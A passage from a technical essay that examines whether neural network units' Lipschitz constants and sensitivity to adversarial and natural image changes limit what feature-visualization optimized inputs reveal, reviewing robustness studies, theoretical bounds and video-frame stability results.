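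Computing the Jacobian at all 1.2 million ImageNet training images, for one saved version of a network, takes almost as much computation as training the network, so the ImageNet estimates rely on samples, except for one full computation on ResNet-18. The steepest slope over the full training set was about 279, while random subsets of 50,000 images gave 221 on average and subsets of 200,000 gave 249. Averaging pairs of the 1,000 images with the steepest slopes produced images unlike any in the training set. The slopes at these mixtures were higher, but by less than a factor of two. In small fully connected networks, adding random noise to the inputs made little difference to the slopes.

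These checks make it unlikely that the true constant near photographs is close to the upper bounds. They are weaker evidence that the lower bound is nearly exact, because none of them involved a direct search for the steepest point. The PGD attack was aimed at raising the loss, and the mixtures and noisy inputs were only samples. Khromov and Singh also did not include optimized inputs, although the guarantee in the inequality for step 2 depends on the constant around the optimized input.

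The maximum slope over many images can also be much higher than the slope at a typical image. In ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, most images had fairly low slopes and a small minority had much higher ones. Misclassified images had high slopes more often, but the correlation between an image's slope and its loss was only 0.03.

### Ordinary and robust classifiers

The most direct comparison of ordinary and robust training comes from Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. They used an attack-style search to estimate

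$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ \max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \frac{\|f(x_i)-f(x_i')\|_1}{\|x_i-x_i'\|_\infty},$$

where $f$ gives all the class outputs, the numerator adds up their absolute changes, and the average runs over $N$ test images. The search took ten steps of size $\varepsilon/5$, each along the gradient of the ratio.

Their Restricted ImageNet contains nine broad classes assembled from ImageNet, with images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. They trained a ResNet-50 on it and used a perturbation size of 0.005, slightly more than one step on the 8-bit scale. For CIFAR-10 they used a wide residual network and a perturbation size of 0.031, or about 8/255. The training methods differ in what they penalize:

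- *Gradient regularization* penalizes the gradient of the loss at each training image.
- *Locally linear regularization* is the method of Qin and colleagues, which penalizes errors in the linear approximation.
- *Robust self-training* adds the loss on ordinary images to the loss on adversarial ones.
- *TRADES* penalizes the difference between the outputs for an image and for its perturbed version, with a weight $\beta$.

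The table gives the estimated constant for each method, followed by accuracy on ordinary test images and on images attacked with PGD.

| Training method | Restricted ImageNet: constant | Ordinary / attacked | CIFAR-10: constant | Ordinary / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32,229 | 93.5% / 7.9% | 426 | 93.8% / 0.0% |
| Locally linear regularization | 4,796 | 93.4% / 52.6% | 95 | 91.4% / 22.1% |
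| Gradient regularization | 887 | 88.5% / 62.1% | 29 | 80.7% / 21.3% |
| Robust self-training (adversarial loss weighted double) | 394 | 91.1% / 81.4% | 24 | 83.9% / 41.8% |
| Adversarial training | 288 | 90.3% / 82.3% | 26 | 83.5% / 43.5% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 2,145 | 92.3% / 79.9% | 28 | 85.0% / 43.7% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 201 | 88.9% / 82.1% | 13 | 84.5% / 48.6% |

On Restricted ImageNet, adversarial training reduced the local Lipschitz constant by a factor of 112 and the strongest version of TRADES reduced it by a factor of 160, while ordinary accuracy fell by three to five percentage points. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training and related methods reduced the constant from 426 to between 13 and 28. Each result comes from a single training run.

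At a slope of 32,229, a perturbation of size 0.005 would change the nine class outputs by 161 in total, or about 18 each. After adversarial training, the total would be 1.4. Yang and colleagues don't say whether the outputs are scores or probabilities, but they are probably scores, because the absolute changes in a set of probabilities can't add up to more than 2. With probabilities, a constant of 32,229 would therefore require a perturbation smaller than 0.0001, far below the search's step size of 0.001.

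Yang and colleagues conclude that the more robust methods also produce the smoothest networks. This holds for the broad contrast between ordinary and adversarial training, but not for every pair of methods. On CIFAR-10, gradient regularization gave almost the same constant as TRADES with $\beta=1$, but only half the accuracy under attack. On Restricted ImageNet, TRADES with $\beta=1$ gave a constant more than twice as large as gradient regularization, but its accuracy under attack was 18 points higher. A label changes only when another class's score exceeds the correct class's score, so robustness also depends on the initial gap between them.

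Results on smaller problems follow the broad pattern. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the constant fell from 150 with ordinary training to 5 with the strongest version of TRADES. On MNIST, with ordinary training, the constant was 67 for a smaller network and 23 for a larger one. Yang and colleagues also tried dropout, which switches off random units during training. Adding it to TRADES lowered the constant further, to 3.3 on SVHN and 8.1 on CIFAR-10, but adding it to adversarial training on CIFAR-10 raised the constant from 26 to 32.

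### Does classification require a steep slope?

If photographs from different classes were sometimes almost identical, a classifier would have to change its output steeply between them. Yang and colleagues checked for such pairs by finding, for every training image, the nearest training image from another class, measuring distance in the sup norm.

| Dataset | Perturbation size | Smallest distance | Average distance |
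|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.479 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.264 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.492 |

These figures leave out a few images from SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, mainly very noisy ones and duplicates with conflicting labels. On Restricted ImageNet, the closest remaining pair from different classes is 0.18 apart, 36 times the perturbation size. Test images are at least 0.224 from any training image of another class.

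Two images are far apart in the sup norm if even one pixel value differs greatly. Class membership has little effect on the typical distance. When Yang and colleagues assigned the labels at random, the average distance on Restricted ImageNet fell only from 0.492 to 0.485. The minimum fell to zero because some duplicate images in the dataset received different labels.

They then proved that such a separation allows a classifier to be both accurate and robust. Suppose images from different classes are always at least $2r$ apart. For each class $i$, define

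$$f_i(x)=\frac1r\,\operatorname{dist}(x,\mathcal X_i),$$

where $\mathcal X_i$ is the set of all images of that class, and choose the class with the lowest value. Moving an image by some distance can't change its distance to a set by more than that, so each $f_i$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/r$. An image from class $y$ has $f_y(x)=0$, while every other $f_i(x)$ is at least 2. A perturbation of size less than $r$ changes each value by less than 1, so the correct class remains the lowest.

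With the distances from Restricted ImageNet, $r$ is 0.09 and the constant is about 11 per class output, or at most 100 for all nine together. These values aren't directly comparable with the constants in the table of training methods, because the networks' scores may lie further apart than 2. They do show that a classifier can separate these images without being steep.

Building such a classifier requires every image of each class, including ones that nobody has photographed yet. To check that ordinary networks can represent a robust solution, Yang and colleagues trained some with access to the test images. On CIFAR-10, the network classified 100.00% of the test images correctly, and 99.99% under attack. This result doesn't measure performance on new images, and robust training generalized poorly when they kept the test images separate. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 reached 99.8% accuracy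 on the training images but only 83.5% on the test images, and under attack the gap between training and test accuracy was 50 percentage points. Yang and colleagues therefore attribute the conflict between accuracy and robustness to current training methods rather than to the images.

### Comparing figures from different studies

Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, report sup-norm local constants for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation size of 2/255. The constant was 66 after adversarial training and 21 after certified training, which trains a network on provable bounds instead of attacks. It was 17 after their method, which replaces selected ReLUs with linear functions and then continues adversarial training.

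Han and Kim's figure of 66 is two and a half times the 26 that Yang and colleagues found for adversarial training on the same dataset, but this difference doesn't show which network is steeper. Yang and colleagues added up the changes in all ten outputs, whereas Han and Kim took only the largest change, so for the same network the first method should tend to give the higher figure. But the networks and perturbation sizes also differ, and Han and Kim define the constant over every pair of points in the region instead of measuring from the original image.

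Even within their study, a lower constant didn't always mean more resistance to actual attacks. Compared with adversarial training, their method raised the share of images with a provably stable label from 36.7% to 52.0%, but lowered accuracy under PGD attack from 63.0% to 56.4%.

The choice of norm can affect the reported constant even more than the definition does. For an image with $n$ pixel values, the Euclidean size of a perturbation lies between 1 and $\sqrt n$ times its sup norm. The images in Restricted ImageNet have 12,288 values, so a ratio of 32,229 in the sup norm could be anywhere from 291 to 32,229 in the Euclidean norm for the same network and perturbation. The Euclidean ratio will be near the lower end if the perturbation changes most pixel values by about the same amount, as sup-norm attacks often do.

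Pixel scale has a similar effect. As is common, Khromov and Singh subtracted an average from each ImageNet pixel value and divided by a standard deviation of about 0.225. With pixel values from 0 to 1, their constant of 279 for ResNet-18 would be about 1,200, and the constant of 1.44 for AlexNet would be 367. The ratio between them falls from 194 to a little over three. The two constants are still not directly comparable, because one describes class scores and the other a convolutional layer.

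The scale of the output is just as arbitrary. Multiplying all the class scores by ten leaves every predicted label unchanged but makes the constant ten times larger. Converting the scores to probabilities makes the constant smaller, and dramatically so in one of the networks that Khromov and Singh tested. A constant is meaningful only relative to how much the output normally varies, which is why Guo and colleagues divided the change in each unit's output by that output's standard deviation.

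Nearly all of these constants also combine many outputs, and most describe class scores instead of hidden units. A combined constant only loosely bounds the gradient of any single output. If the Jacobian of ResNet-18's 1,000 class scores has a norm of 279 at some image, the steepest single score there has a gradient of length between about 9 ($279/\sqrt{1000}$) and 279. The AlexNet figures do describe a hidden layer, but they show only that no unit in it had a gradient longer than 367 at any of the 500 sampled photographs. The slope and normal range of a single channel, such as 143 in mixed4a, would have to be measured separately.

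## Does high sensitivity defeat the inference from an optimized input?

A large Lipschitz constant $L$ weakens the guarantee behind step 2, that a photograph at a distance $d$ from the optimized input $x^*$ has an activation of at least $f(x^*)-Ld$. The activation can never fall below the unit's minimum, so this guarantee is informative only if $Ld$ is smaller than the unit's range, $R=f_{\max}-f_{\min}$. It places the activation in the upper half of the range only if $Ld$ is smaller than $R/2$.

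Nobody can get a better guarantee from the same information. Beliakov (2026), in *Fitting scattered data with optional monotonicity constraints on GPU*, treats the general problem of predicting a function from a few known values and a known Lipschitz constant. Each known value minus the constant times the distance to the new point is a lower bound, and the value plus that product is an upper bound. Functions that have that constant and fit the known values can reach both the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound, so the best guess is halfway between the two. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the same solution. In the earlier example, the guaranteed minimum is 4 and the unit's maximum is 10, so the best guess is 7, which is wrong by at most 3.

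### The guarantee with measured constants

The constants that Yang and colleagues measured on Restricted ImageNet roughly show how this works in practice. Each constant covers nine class outputs together, so the steepest output at an image accounts for at least a ninth of the total. The table uses that ninth, which favors the guarantee. It shows how far the activation could fall at three sup-norm distances. The first two, 0.18 and 0.492, are the smallest and average distances from a training image to its nearest neighbor in another class. The third, 1, is the largest distance possible.

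| Training method | Constant per output | Possible fall at 0.18 | At 0.492 | At 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3,581 | 645 | 1,762 | 3,581 |
| Adversarial training | 32 | 5.8 | 15.7 | 32 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 22 | 4.0 | 11.0 | 22 |

These figures are only an illustration, because Yang and colleagues searched within a distance of 0.005 and the table applies their constants at up to 200 times that distance. This doesn't exaggerate the problem, since a local Lipschitz constant can't shrink as the region around an image grows. A more serious limitation is that they measured the constants around photographs. The constant around an optimized input could be higher or lower, and one reason it could be lower is that the gradient vanishes at a smooth peak.

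For the ordinary network, the guarantee at the average distance would exclude something only if a class output had a range of more than 1,762, which is about 98 times the change caused by a perturbation of 0.005. Outputs for photographs evidently don't vary that widely, because this small perturbation changes most of the labels. Optimized inputs usually activate a unit more strongly than photographs do, but they would have to activate it many times more strongly for the guarantee to exclude anything.

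The robust networks come closer. Suppose, for illustration, that a class output has a range of 20. After adversarial training, the output at a distance of 0.492 would be at least 4.3 above its minimum, which excludes the bottom fifth of the range. With TRADES, it would be at least 9 above the minimum, still just under half the range. At a distance of 1, the guarantee excludes nothing for either network.

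Distances near 1 are probably the relevant ones, since a large difference in a single pixel value is enough to produce them. The average of 0.492 is for the closest match among some 258,000 training images. Typical pairs are farther apart, and an optimized input is likely to differ from a photograph by more than 0.492.

### What the two extreme images reveal

A researcher might know something about a unit besides its Lipschitz constant. Geirhos and colleagues worked out what a user can learn from optimized inputs under a series of assumptions. In their idealized version of feature visualization, the user receives, without error, the images that maximize and minimize the unit's activation and the activation for each. Pixel values and activations lie between 0 and 1. The user may then apply any rule to this information to predict the unit's activation for every possible image.

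A guess halfway between the minimum and maximum activation is never wrong by more than $R/2$. In this theory, the extreme images are useful only if they allow a better prediction than that, or at least show whether a new image's activation is nearer to the maximum or the minimum.

If two functions share the same extreme images and activations, a rule must make the same prediction for both. If the functions differ by some amount at a third image, the rule is wrong there by at least half that amount for one of them. Each proof therefore uses two such functions that differ widely and both fit what the user knows. In the results below, $D$ is the distance between the maximizing and the minimizing image.

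| What the user knows about the unit | Worst error no rule can avoid | Is a new image nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $R/2$ | Unpredictable |
| It is part of a neural network | $R/2$ | Unpredictable |
| It is piecewise linear | $R/2$ | Unpredictable |
| It is monotone | $R/2$ | Unpredictable |
| It is convex | At least $R/4$ | Unpredictable |
| Its Lipschitz constant is at most $L$ | $R/2$ if $LD\ge 2R$ | Predictable only for small $L$ |
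| It is affine, with several inputs | $R/2$ in some cases | Unpredictable in those cases |
| It is affine, with one input | 0 | Predictable |
| It is constant | 0 | Predictable |

A monotone unit's activation either never falls or never rises as pixel values increase. An affine unit computes a weighted sum plus a constant. The two functions described earlier, an early ramp and a late one, differ by their entire range at the midpoint. Both are monotone and piecewise linear, and a network can compute them, so they determine the answer in the rows from "nothing" to "monotone".

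Knowing that the network fits its training data as well as possible doesn't help. Geirhos and colleagues imagine a dataset of uniformly random images, each labeled 1 with probability equal to the ramp's value at that image. A network that minimizes the expected loss on this dataset computes exactly that ramp.

Convexity limits the error because the activation between two images can't rise above the straight line joining its values at those images. But one convex function can climb steadily from the minimum to the maximum while another stays flat until halfway and then climbs to the same maximum. The two differ by half the range at the midpoint, so any rule that estimates the midpoint activation from the endpoint values is wrong by at least a quarter of the range for one of them.

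Geirhos and colleagues also turned real networks into such pairs. In one layer of a ResNet-50, they added a filter with a strongly negative bias and a ReLU to each of the 512 units. Photographs never activated a unit enough to switch the filter on, but optimized inputs did. All 512 units then had nearly the same optimized input, while the network's accuracy on photographs did not change.

Their theory suggests that optimized inputs are more reliable when $L$ is small enough, so they repeated this with a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with changes of up to 4/255. In this network, photographs and optimized inputs produced more similar activations, and for some units a photograph produced a slightly higher activation than the optimized input. They therefore set the bias using the 99th percentile of the activations on photographs instead of the maximum. The manipulation succeeded again, and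 accuracy fell only from 63.92% to 63.78%. However, the added filters may have made the units steeper, so this experiment doesn't show that a unit with a small Lipschitz constant can mislead in the same way.

### When does knowing the slope help?

The early and late ramps each climb through the whole range $R$ in half the distance $D$, so their slope is $2R/D$. If a user knows only that the Lipschitz constant is at most $L$, and $L$ is at least this large, the unit could still be either ramp. Hence the condition in the table:

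$$L\,D\ \ge\ 2R.$$

Whenever this condition holds, no rule for predicting the activation for a new image improves on guessing halfway between the maximum and the minimum, and no rule reliably determines which of the two the activation is nearer to. Geirhos and colleagues prove this for one input and extend the result to many inputs by measuring distances in the sup norm.

If $LD$ is smaller than $2R$, the constant does help, at least on the straight line between the two extreme images. At a fraction $t$ of the way from the minimizing to the maximizing image, the activation satisfies

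$$f_{\max}-L(1-t)D\ \le\ f\ \le\ f_{\min}+L\,t\,D.$$

The bounds are $LD-R$ apart, so a guess halfway between them is wrong by at most $(LD-R)/2$. For $LD=1.5R$, the error is at most a quarter of the range. For $LD=R$, the unit's output must follow a straight line, so the error is zero.

Beyond the two extreme images, the activation can turn back toward the other extreme, so some uncertainty remains. Geirhos and colleagues' lower bound on this uncertainty is too high. Suppose a unit with one input reaches its minimum activation at input 0.6 and its maximum at input 0.9, with an activation range $R$ of 0.2 and a Lipschitz constant of 1. Their formula implies an unavoidable error of 0.6, but guessing the midpoint of the activation range is never wrong by more than 0.1. Their construction supports a lower bound of only half the formula's value, capped at $R/2$.

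### How small a swing rules the guarantee out?

Adversarial perturbations provide a quick test of the condition. If a perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ changes the activation by $s$ at any image, then $L$ is at least $s/\varepsilon$, and $LD\ge 2R$ follows as soon as

$$\frac{s}{R}\ \ge\ \frac{2\varepsilon}{D}.$$

With $D=1$ and $\varepsilon=4/255$, the right-hand side is 0.031, so a single perturbation of this size that changes the unit's activation by about 3% of its range is enough to show that the Lipschitz constant doesn't help. Because the constant is global, the perturbation can be applied to any image, including random noise.

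The condition for a useful guarantee was nearly impossible to meet from the start, so this result isn't decisive against optimized inputs. The activation has to rise by $R$ over the distance $D$, so $LD$ is at least $R$. On the line between the extreme images, 4/255 is about one sixty-fourth of the way, so at least one step of that length must change the activation by 1.6% of the range or more. A useful guarantee thus requires the largest change over any step of that size to be between 1.6% and 3.1%. A unit that stays at its minimum for more than half of the way and then rises to its maximum fails this condition, even if it has no adversarial examples in the usual sense. Yet one would expect a selective detector to behave this way.

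The percentages also refer to the range over all possible images, which can be far wider than the range over photographs. In the earlier example of a linear unit with 150,528 random weights, a perturbation of 4/255 moved the activation by 4.9, or about 24 standard deviations. But the unit's range over all possible images is the sum of the absolute values of its weights, about 310, so the same change is 1.6% of the range, which is the lowest sensitivity a unit can have by the theorem's standard.

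For the same reason, Guo and colleagues' finding that small perturbations moved units by more than ten standard deviations doesn't directly show whether those units exceed the 3% threshold. Determining that would also require the units' activations on the maximizing and minimizing images. Even passing the test would be of little practical use if, as in the linear example, activations on photographs occupied only a tiny part of the full range. In that example, a prediction accurate to within a tenth of the range could be off by as much as 31, while activations on photographs typically vary by about 0.2.

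### A steep unit that its optimized input describes completely

High sensitivity doesn't by itself prevent an optimized input from describing a unit. Let a unit compute $f(x)=w\cdot x+c$, and measure each pixel value from mid-gray, so that it can be positive or negative. Allow every image whose Euclidean length is at most $\rho$. These images form a ball. The weighted sum is largest when the image points in the same direction as the weights:

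$$x^*=\rho\,\frac{w}{\|w\|},\qquad f(x^*)=c+\rho\,\|w\|.$$

The minimizing image is $-x^*$, and the range is $R=2\rho\|w\|$. The activation for any image is then

$$f(x)=\frac{f_{\max}+f_{\min}}{2}+\frac R2\cdot\frac{x\cdot x^*}{\rho^2}.$$

A user who has the two extreme images and their activations can compute the right-hand side for any image, and so predict its activation exactly. Multiplying all the weights by 1,000 makes every adversarial perturbation 1,000 times as effective, but the optimized input stays the same and the formula remains exact. If $c$ is zero and a photograph has length $\rho$, its activation is the maximum times the cosine of the angle between the photograph and the optimized input.

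Erhan and colleagues kept the length of the image vector fixed during optimization. They pointed out that the optimized input for a first-layer unit is then proportional to the unit's filter, because the unit's total input is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. When they tried to keep the pixel values between 0 and 1 for handwritten digits, the results were worse. They reasoned that an optimized input that shows a filter doesn't have to be a valid image.

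A regularizer can have the same effect even when pixel values must stay in that range. Let $g$ be a uniformly mid-gray image, and maximize $w\cdot x+c-\lambda\|x-g\|_2^2$ instead of the activation alone. The solution is

$$x^*=g+\frac{w}{2\lambda},$$

provided that $\lambda$ is at least as large as the largest absolute weight, which keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1. The difference between the optimized input and gray then gives all the weights, and the activation at $x^*$ gives the constant. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that regularization could make affine units predictable in this way.

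Such predictions require a calculation with exact pixel values. If the weights are random, the optimized input looks like static, and a person would learn very little by comparing it with photographs by eye. The formula also requires the unit to be linear over the whole distance to the photograph, but the evidence for near-linearity in trained networks concerns much shorter distances.

### The same unit in a box

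Without a regularizer or a limit on the input vector's length, the only constraint is that each pixel value lies between 0 and 1. Maximizing a weighted sum of the pixels then sets every pixel with a positive weight to 1 and every pixel with a negative weight to 0, so the optimized input shows the sign of each weight but not its size.

Two pixels, $a$ and $b$, are enough to show what this loses. Compare

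$$f_1=0.9a+0.1b\qquad\text{and}\qquad f_2=0.1a+0.9b.$$

Both units have a minimum of 0 at $(0,0)$ and a maximum of 1 at $(1,1)$, but at $(1,0)$ one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1. A user who sees only the extreme images and their activations can't tell which unit produced them, and any prediction for $(1,0)$ is wrong by at least 0.4 for one of the units.

With more pixels, the activation depends on how well each pixel matches the optimized input:

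$$f(x)=f_{\min}+\sum_i|w_i|\,\big(1-|x_i-x_i^*|\big).$$

The absolute weights add up to $R$, so the activation, as a share of the range, is a weighted average of these matches. Without knowing the weights, we can conclude only that this share lies between the worst match and the best. A photograph usually contains some pixels that match the optimized input closely and others that don't match it at all, in which case almost any activation is possible.

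Geirhos and colleagues' theorem about affine units with two inputs covers a different case. It gives an unavoidable error of $R/2$ only if the two pixel values differ from each other in both the maximizing and the minimizing image, which means that the weights have opposite signs. In the proof, they wrongly treat a unit with its minimum at $(0,0)$ as fully recoverable. The activation at $(0,0)$ gives the constant, but if the maximum is at $(1,1)$, the extremes determine only the sum of the two weights, as $f_1$ and $f_2$ show. Swapping black and white in one pixel turns one case into the other, so the signs of the weights make no difference. Their conclusion that optimized inputs can't guarantee good predictions for affine units with several inputs therefore holds more widely than their theorem states.

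The example also affects their result on Lipschitz constants. In the sup norm, the Lipschitz constant $L$, the range $R$ and the distance $D$ between the extreme images are all 1 for both $f_1$ and $f_2$, so $LD$ equals $R$, its lowest possible value. If the unit had a single input, this would completely determine its activation on the line between the extremes. With two inputs, a user still can't tell whether the activation at $(1,0)$ is closer to the maximum or the minimum. So a unit can be as smooth as its range allows and still be unpredictable. Smoothness isn't necessary for prediction either, since an arbitrarily steep unit in the ball is fully predictable.

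### Worst cases and typical units

Other theorists have found similar limits for explanations of individual predictions. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) calls an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that a user still considers possible after seeing a prediction. Complexity here means how well the functions in the set can fit random labels. By this standard, the gradient at an input is uninformative if the user knows only that the function is differentiable, but informative if the user also knows that gradients and curvature are low. An explanation can also be informative if it holds throughout a neighborhood instead of at one point. The paper deals with tabular data and doesn't cover optimized inputs, but it too makes the value of an explanation depend on what the user already knows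 about the function.

All these results concern what a user can be sure of. Geirhos and colleagues stress that theirs are worst-case results, in which a rule fails if it predicts even one image badly. For the early and late ramps, knowing the extreme points improves the average prediction, even though it doesn't identify the ramp. Suppose the minimum is at input 0 and the maximum at input 1, and a user guesses that the activation follows a straight line between them. This guess is off by half the range at the midpoint, as the theorem requires, but by only 25% of the range when averaged over all inputs. Always guessing halfway between the minimum and maximum activation gives an average error of 37.5%.

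The theory also has to be consistent with experiments in which people used optimized inputs to predict which of two photographs would activate a unit more strongly, and did better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues see no contradiction. A person's way of reading optimized inputs may suit some units, but for each such unit, the same class of functions contains another that would mislead that person, and nobody knows how to tell in advance which kind a unit is. How much this matters depends on how often training produces units that mislead.

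Geirhos and colleagues give arguments on both sides of whether ordinary training produces functions like their counterexamples. The counterexamples are very simple, and each belongs to a large family of similar functions, so training could easily learn them. But the training data may make such functions rare. Settling this requires knowing which functions stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, tends to produce on realistic data. They leave this problem open and expect that solving it would also mean solving some very large problems in learning theory.

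## Do units swing as much between neighbouring natural images?

Adversarial perturbations, like Geirhos and colleagues' theorems, concern the worst case. They don't show how much channel 143's activation changes between two photographs of the same dog taken a moment apart, because the difference between those photographs wasn't chosen to change it.

### Worst-case and random changes

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, worked out how much an attacker gains from being free to choose a direction. Let $r^*$ be the smallest perturbation, in Euclidean norm, that changes a classifier's label for an image with $n$ pixel values. Now pick $m$ directions at random and allow only combinations of them. The smallest perturbation $r_S$ of this kind that changes the label has a length of about

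$$\|r_S\|\approx\sqrt{\frac nm}\,\|r^*\|.$$

A perturbation along a single random direction must be about $\sqrt n$ times as long as the worst one, or 388 times for a color image 224 pixels on each side. But an attacker who can use just 1% of the directions needs a perturbation only ten times as long.

For a linear classifier, this follows from geometry, because the part of the weight vector that lies within $m$ random directions has about $\sqrt{m/n}$ of its full length. For other classifiers, the proof requires the boundaries with nearby classes to be almost flat. Fawzi and colleagues measure flatness by the largest ball that touches the boundary from either side without crossing it. Its radius must be at least about $5n/m$ times the distance from the image to the boundary. That is 500 times if the attacker can use 1% of the directions, and over 750,000 times for a single random direction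 in the color image.

They tested the formula on 1,000 images for each of four networks, including VGG-19 on ImageNet. When 1% to 25% of the directions were available, the measured lengths averaged at most 10% above the predicted ones. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*, derived the $\sqrt n$ ratio for fully random noise and found the predictions accurate for deep networks too.

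These results concern labels, but the same geometry applies to any unit that is nearly linear over a small region. Suppose the photographs most similar to a given one differ from it along only ten directions, such as shifts, rotations and changes in lighting. If these directions are unrelated to the unit's gradient, a change along them can cause at most $\sqrt{10/150{,}528}$, or 0.8%, of the swing caused by an adversarial change of the same length.

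Differences between real photographs may change a unit's activation more than this. Training adapts units to patterns that occur in photographs, so the directions of these differences are probably related to the gradient. Natural changes are also usually much larger than adversarial ones.

### Three ways for images to be close

Two images can be close in pixel values, close to a viewer, or close in the network's representation, with similar activations in some layer. Images that are close by one of these measures are often far apart by another. A viewer will not notice if a photograph is shifted sideways by one pixel. But if the photograph contains a sharp edge between black and white, the shift changes some pixel values by 1, the largest possible distance in the sup norm. The Euclidean distance is also large. If pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.2 and neighboring pixels have a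 correlation of 0.95, it is about 25, four times the length of an adversarial perturbation that changes every value by 4/255.

Sabour and colleagues produced the opposite mismatch. They altered photographs so that each still looked like the original and had similar pixel values, but its activations in a late layer were close to those of a different photograph.

The guarantee behind step 2 of the inference uses distance in pixel values. Photographs are rarely close in that sense, as the distances that Yang and colleagues measured between classes suggest. A researcher who expects a unit to respond to photographs that resemble an optimized input is relying instead on how similar the images look to a person.

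Closeness in the representation would make step 2 true almost by definition. If the unit's activation $f(x)$ is one entry in the list $\phi(x)$ of a layer's activations, then

$$|f(x)-f(x')|\le\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2.$$

But checking whether a photograph is close in this sense requires running the network on it, which already reveals the unit's activation. The most relevant evidence therefore comes from images that a person would see as nearly identical.

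### Moving a photograph by one pixel

In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) tested six convolutional networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They applied the same kind of one-pixel change to every image instead of searching for harmful changes. In the version closest to ordinary use, they cut a random square out of the photograph, as researchers do during training, resized it to fit the network, and moved the square diagonally by one pixel. In the other versions, they shrank the photograph to 100 pixels on its shorter side, placed it on a larger background, and either moved it or enlarged it by one pixel.

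The predicted labels of VGG-16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 changed for 5% to 14% of cropped photographs and 11% to 29% of small photographs on a black background. The probability of the original top class changed by an average of 3 to 6 percentage points for the crops and 3 to 9 points for the small photographs.

The failures were much more common on atypical photographs. Azulay and Weiss measured typicality by comparing each photograph's activations in a late layer of ResNet-50 with those of the ten most similar training images. The label almost never changed for the most typical photographs but changed nearly 30% of the time for the least typical, even though all of these images were ordinary crops. Typical images of a Tibetan terrier, for instance, are centered close-ups of its face. If individual units follow the same pattern, channel 143 should be fairly stable on close-ups of dogs'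 heads and less stable on a distant dog among other objects.

Azulay and Weiss trace much of the instability to *subsampling*. Many layers compute their output only at about every second position, so a pattern that moves by one pixel may fall between those positions. Blurring first does not fully solve this. In an example adapted from theirs, a layer blurs a single bright point into the row (0, 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0) and keeps every second value, which leaves (0, 4, 4, 0). If the point moves by one position, the layer outputs (1, 6, 1, 0) instead. Both rows add up to 8, but if the next unit subtracts 5 from each value and applies a ReLU, the first row gives only zeros and the second gives an activation of 1.

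A one-pixel shift can switch a channel on or off, even if the channel's activation is an average over all positions. Azulay and Weiss show examples from late layers of ResNet-50 and InceptionResNetV2 in which a channel responds to an object in one place but not at all after the object moves slightly. But when they trained classifiers on the activations of early layers, a one-pixel shift changed the predicted label less than 5% of the time, and this rate rose with depth.

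Instability under shifts has little to do with the steep slopes that attacks exploit. A network without subsampling, trained on CIFAR-10, was perfectly stable under shifts even though nothing in its design limited its slope, and it was about as accurate as a similar network with subsampling. The six networks use designs from 2014 to 2016, the generation of GoogLeNet, so the percentages apply better to the networks in classic work on optimized inputs than to current models.

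### Neighboring video frames

Neighbouring video frames differ by small changes that nobody designed. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) took one frame from each of 3,139 videos in ImageNet-Vid and Youtube-BB, along with up to ten frames before it and ten after it (roughly 0.3 seconds in each direction). Four people reviewed the pairs and discarded the 19% in which the frames looked different or had the wrong label.

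They compared each classifier's accuracy on the original frames with its accuracy on the worst frame in each set of about 20 similar frames, so a single error in a set counted as a failure. Across 45 classifiers, accuracy fell by a median of 16 percentage points on ImageNet-Vid and 10 on Youtube-BB. The table shows accuracy on the original frames, then on the worst similar frames.

| Network | ImageNet-Vid | Youtube-BB |
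|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 67.5% / 52.5% | 57.0% / 43.8% |
| Robust ResNeXt-101 | 54.3% / 40.8% | 53.6% / 43.2% |
| ResNet-152, also trained on video frames | 84.8% / 70.2% | 92.9% / 84.7% |

These drops are serious for anyone who needs a correct label on every frame, but they overstate the difference between typical neighboring frames. In an earlier study by Gu and colleagues, which Shankar and colleagues cite, the best classifiers lost only about 3% in accuracy on frames up to 0.3 seconds away. Shankar and colleagues attribute most of the difference between the two studies' results to their own stricter measure.

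The drops are also small compared with those from attacks. Perturbations of 0.005 per pixel value reduced the accuracy of Yang and colleagues' ordinary network from over 90% to under 10%. The pixel values of neighboring frames usually differ by far more, since even a slight camera movement shifts every edge. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but the gap is very wide.

On Restricted ImageNet, adversarial training reduced the local Lipschitz constant about a hundredfold. If the same steepness caused errors between video frames, a robust network should be much more stable on them. Yet the robust ResNeXt-101 lost 13.5 points on ImageNet-Vid, compared with 15.0 for the ordinary ResNet-50. Shankar and colleagues put its advantage over networks of similar accuracy at only about 3 points. A unit's worst-case sensitivity may therefore be a poor predictor of how much it varies between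 similar photographs.

As with attacks, however, changes in labels are only indirect evidence about units.

### How straight is the path of a video?

Another line of research looks at all the activations of a layer. As a video plays, they trace a path through the space of possible activations. For frames $x_1, x_2, \dots$, let $v_t=\phi(x_{t+1})-\phi(x_t)$ be the step from one frame to the next. The *curvature* at that point is the angle between successive steps:

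$$c_t=\arccos\frac{v_t\cdot v_{t+1}}{\|v_t\|\,\|v_{t+1}\|}.$$

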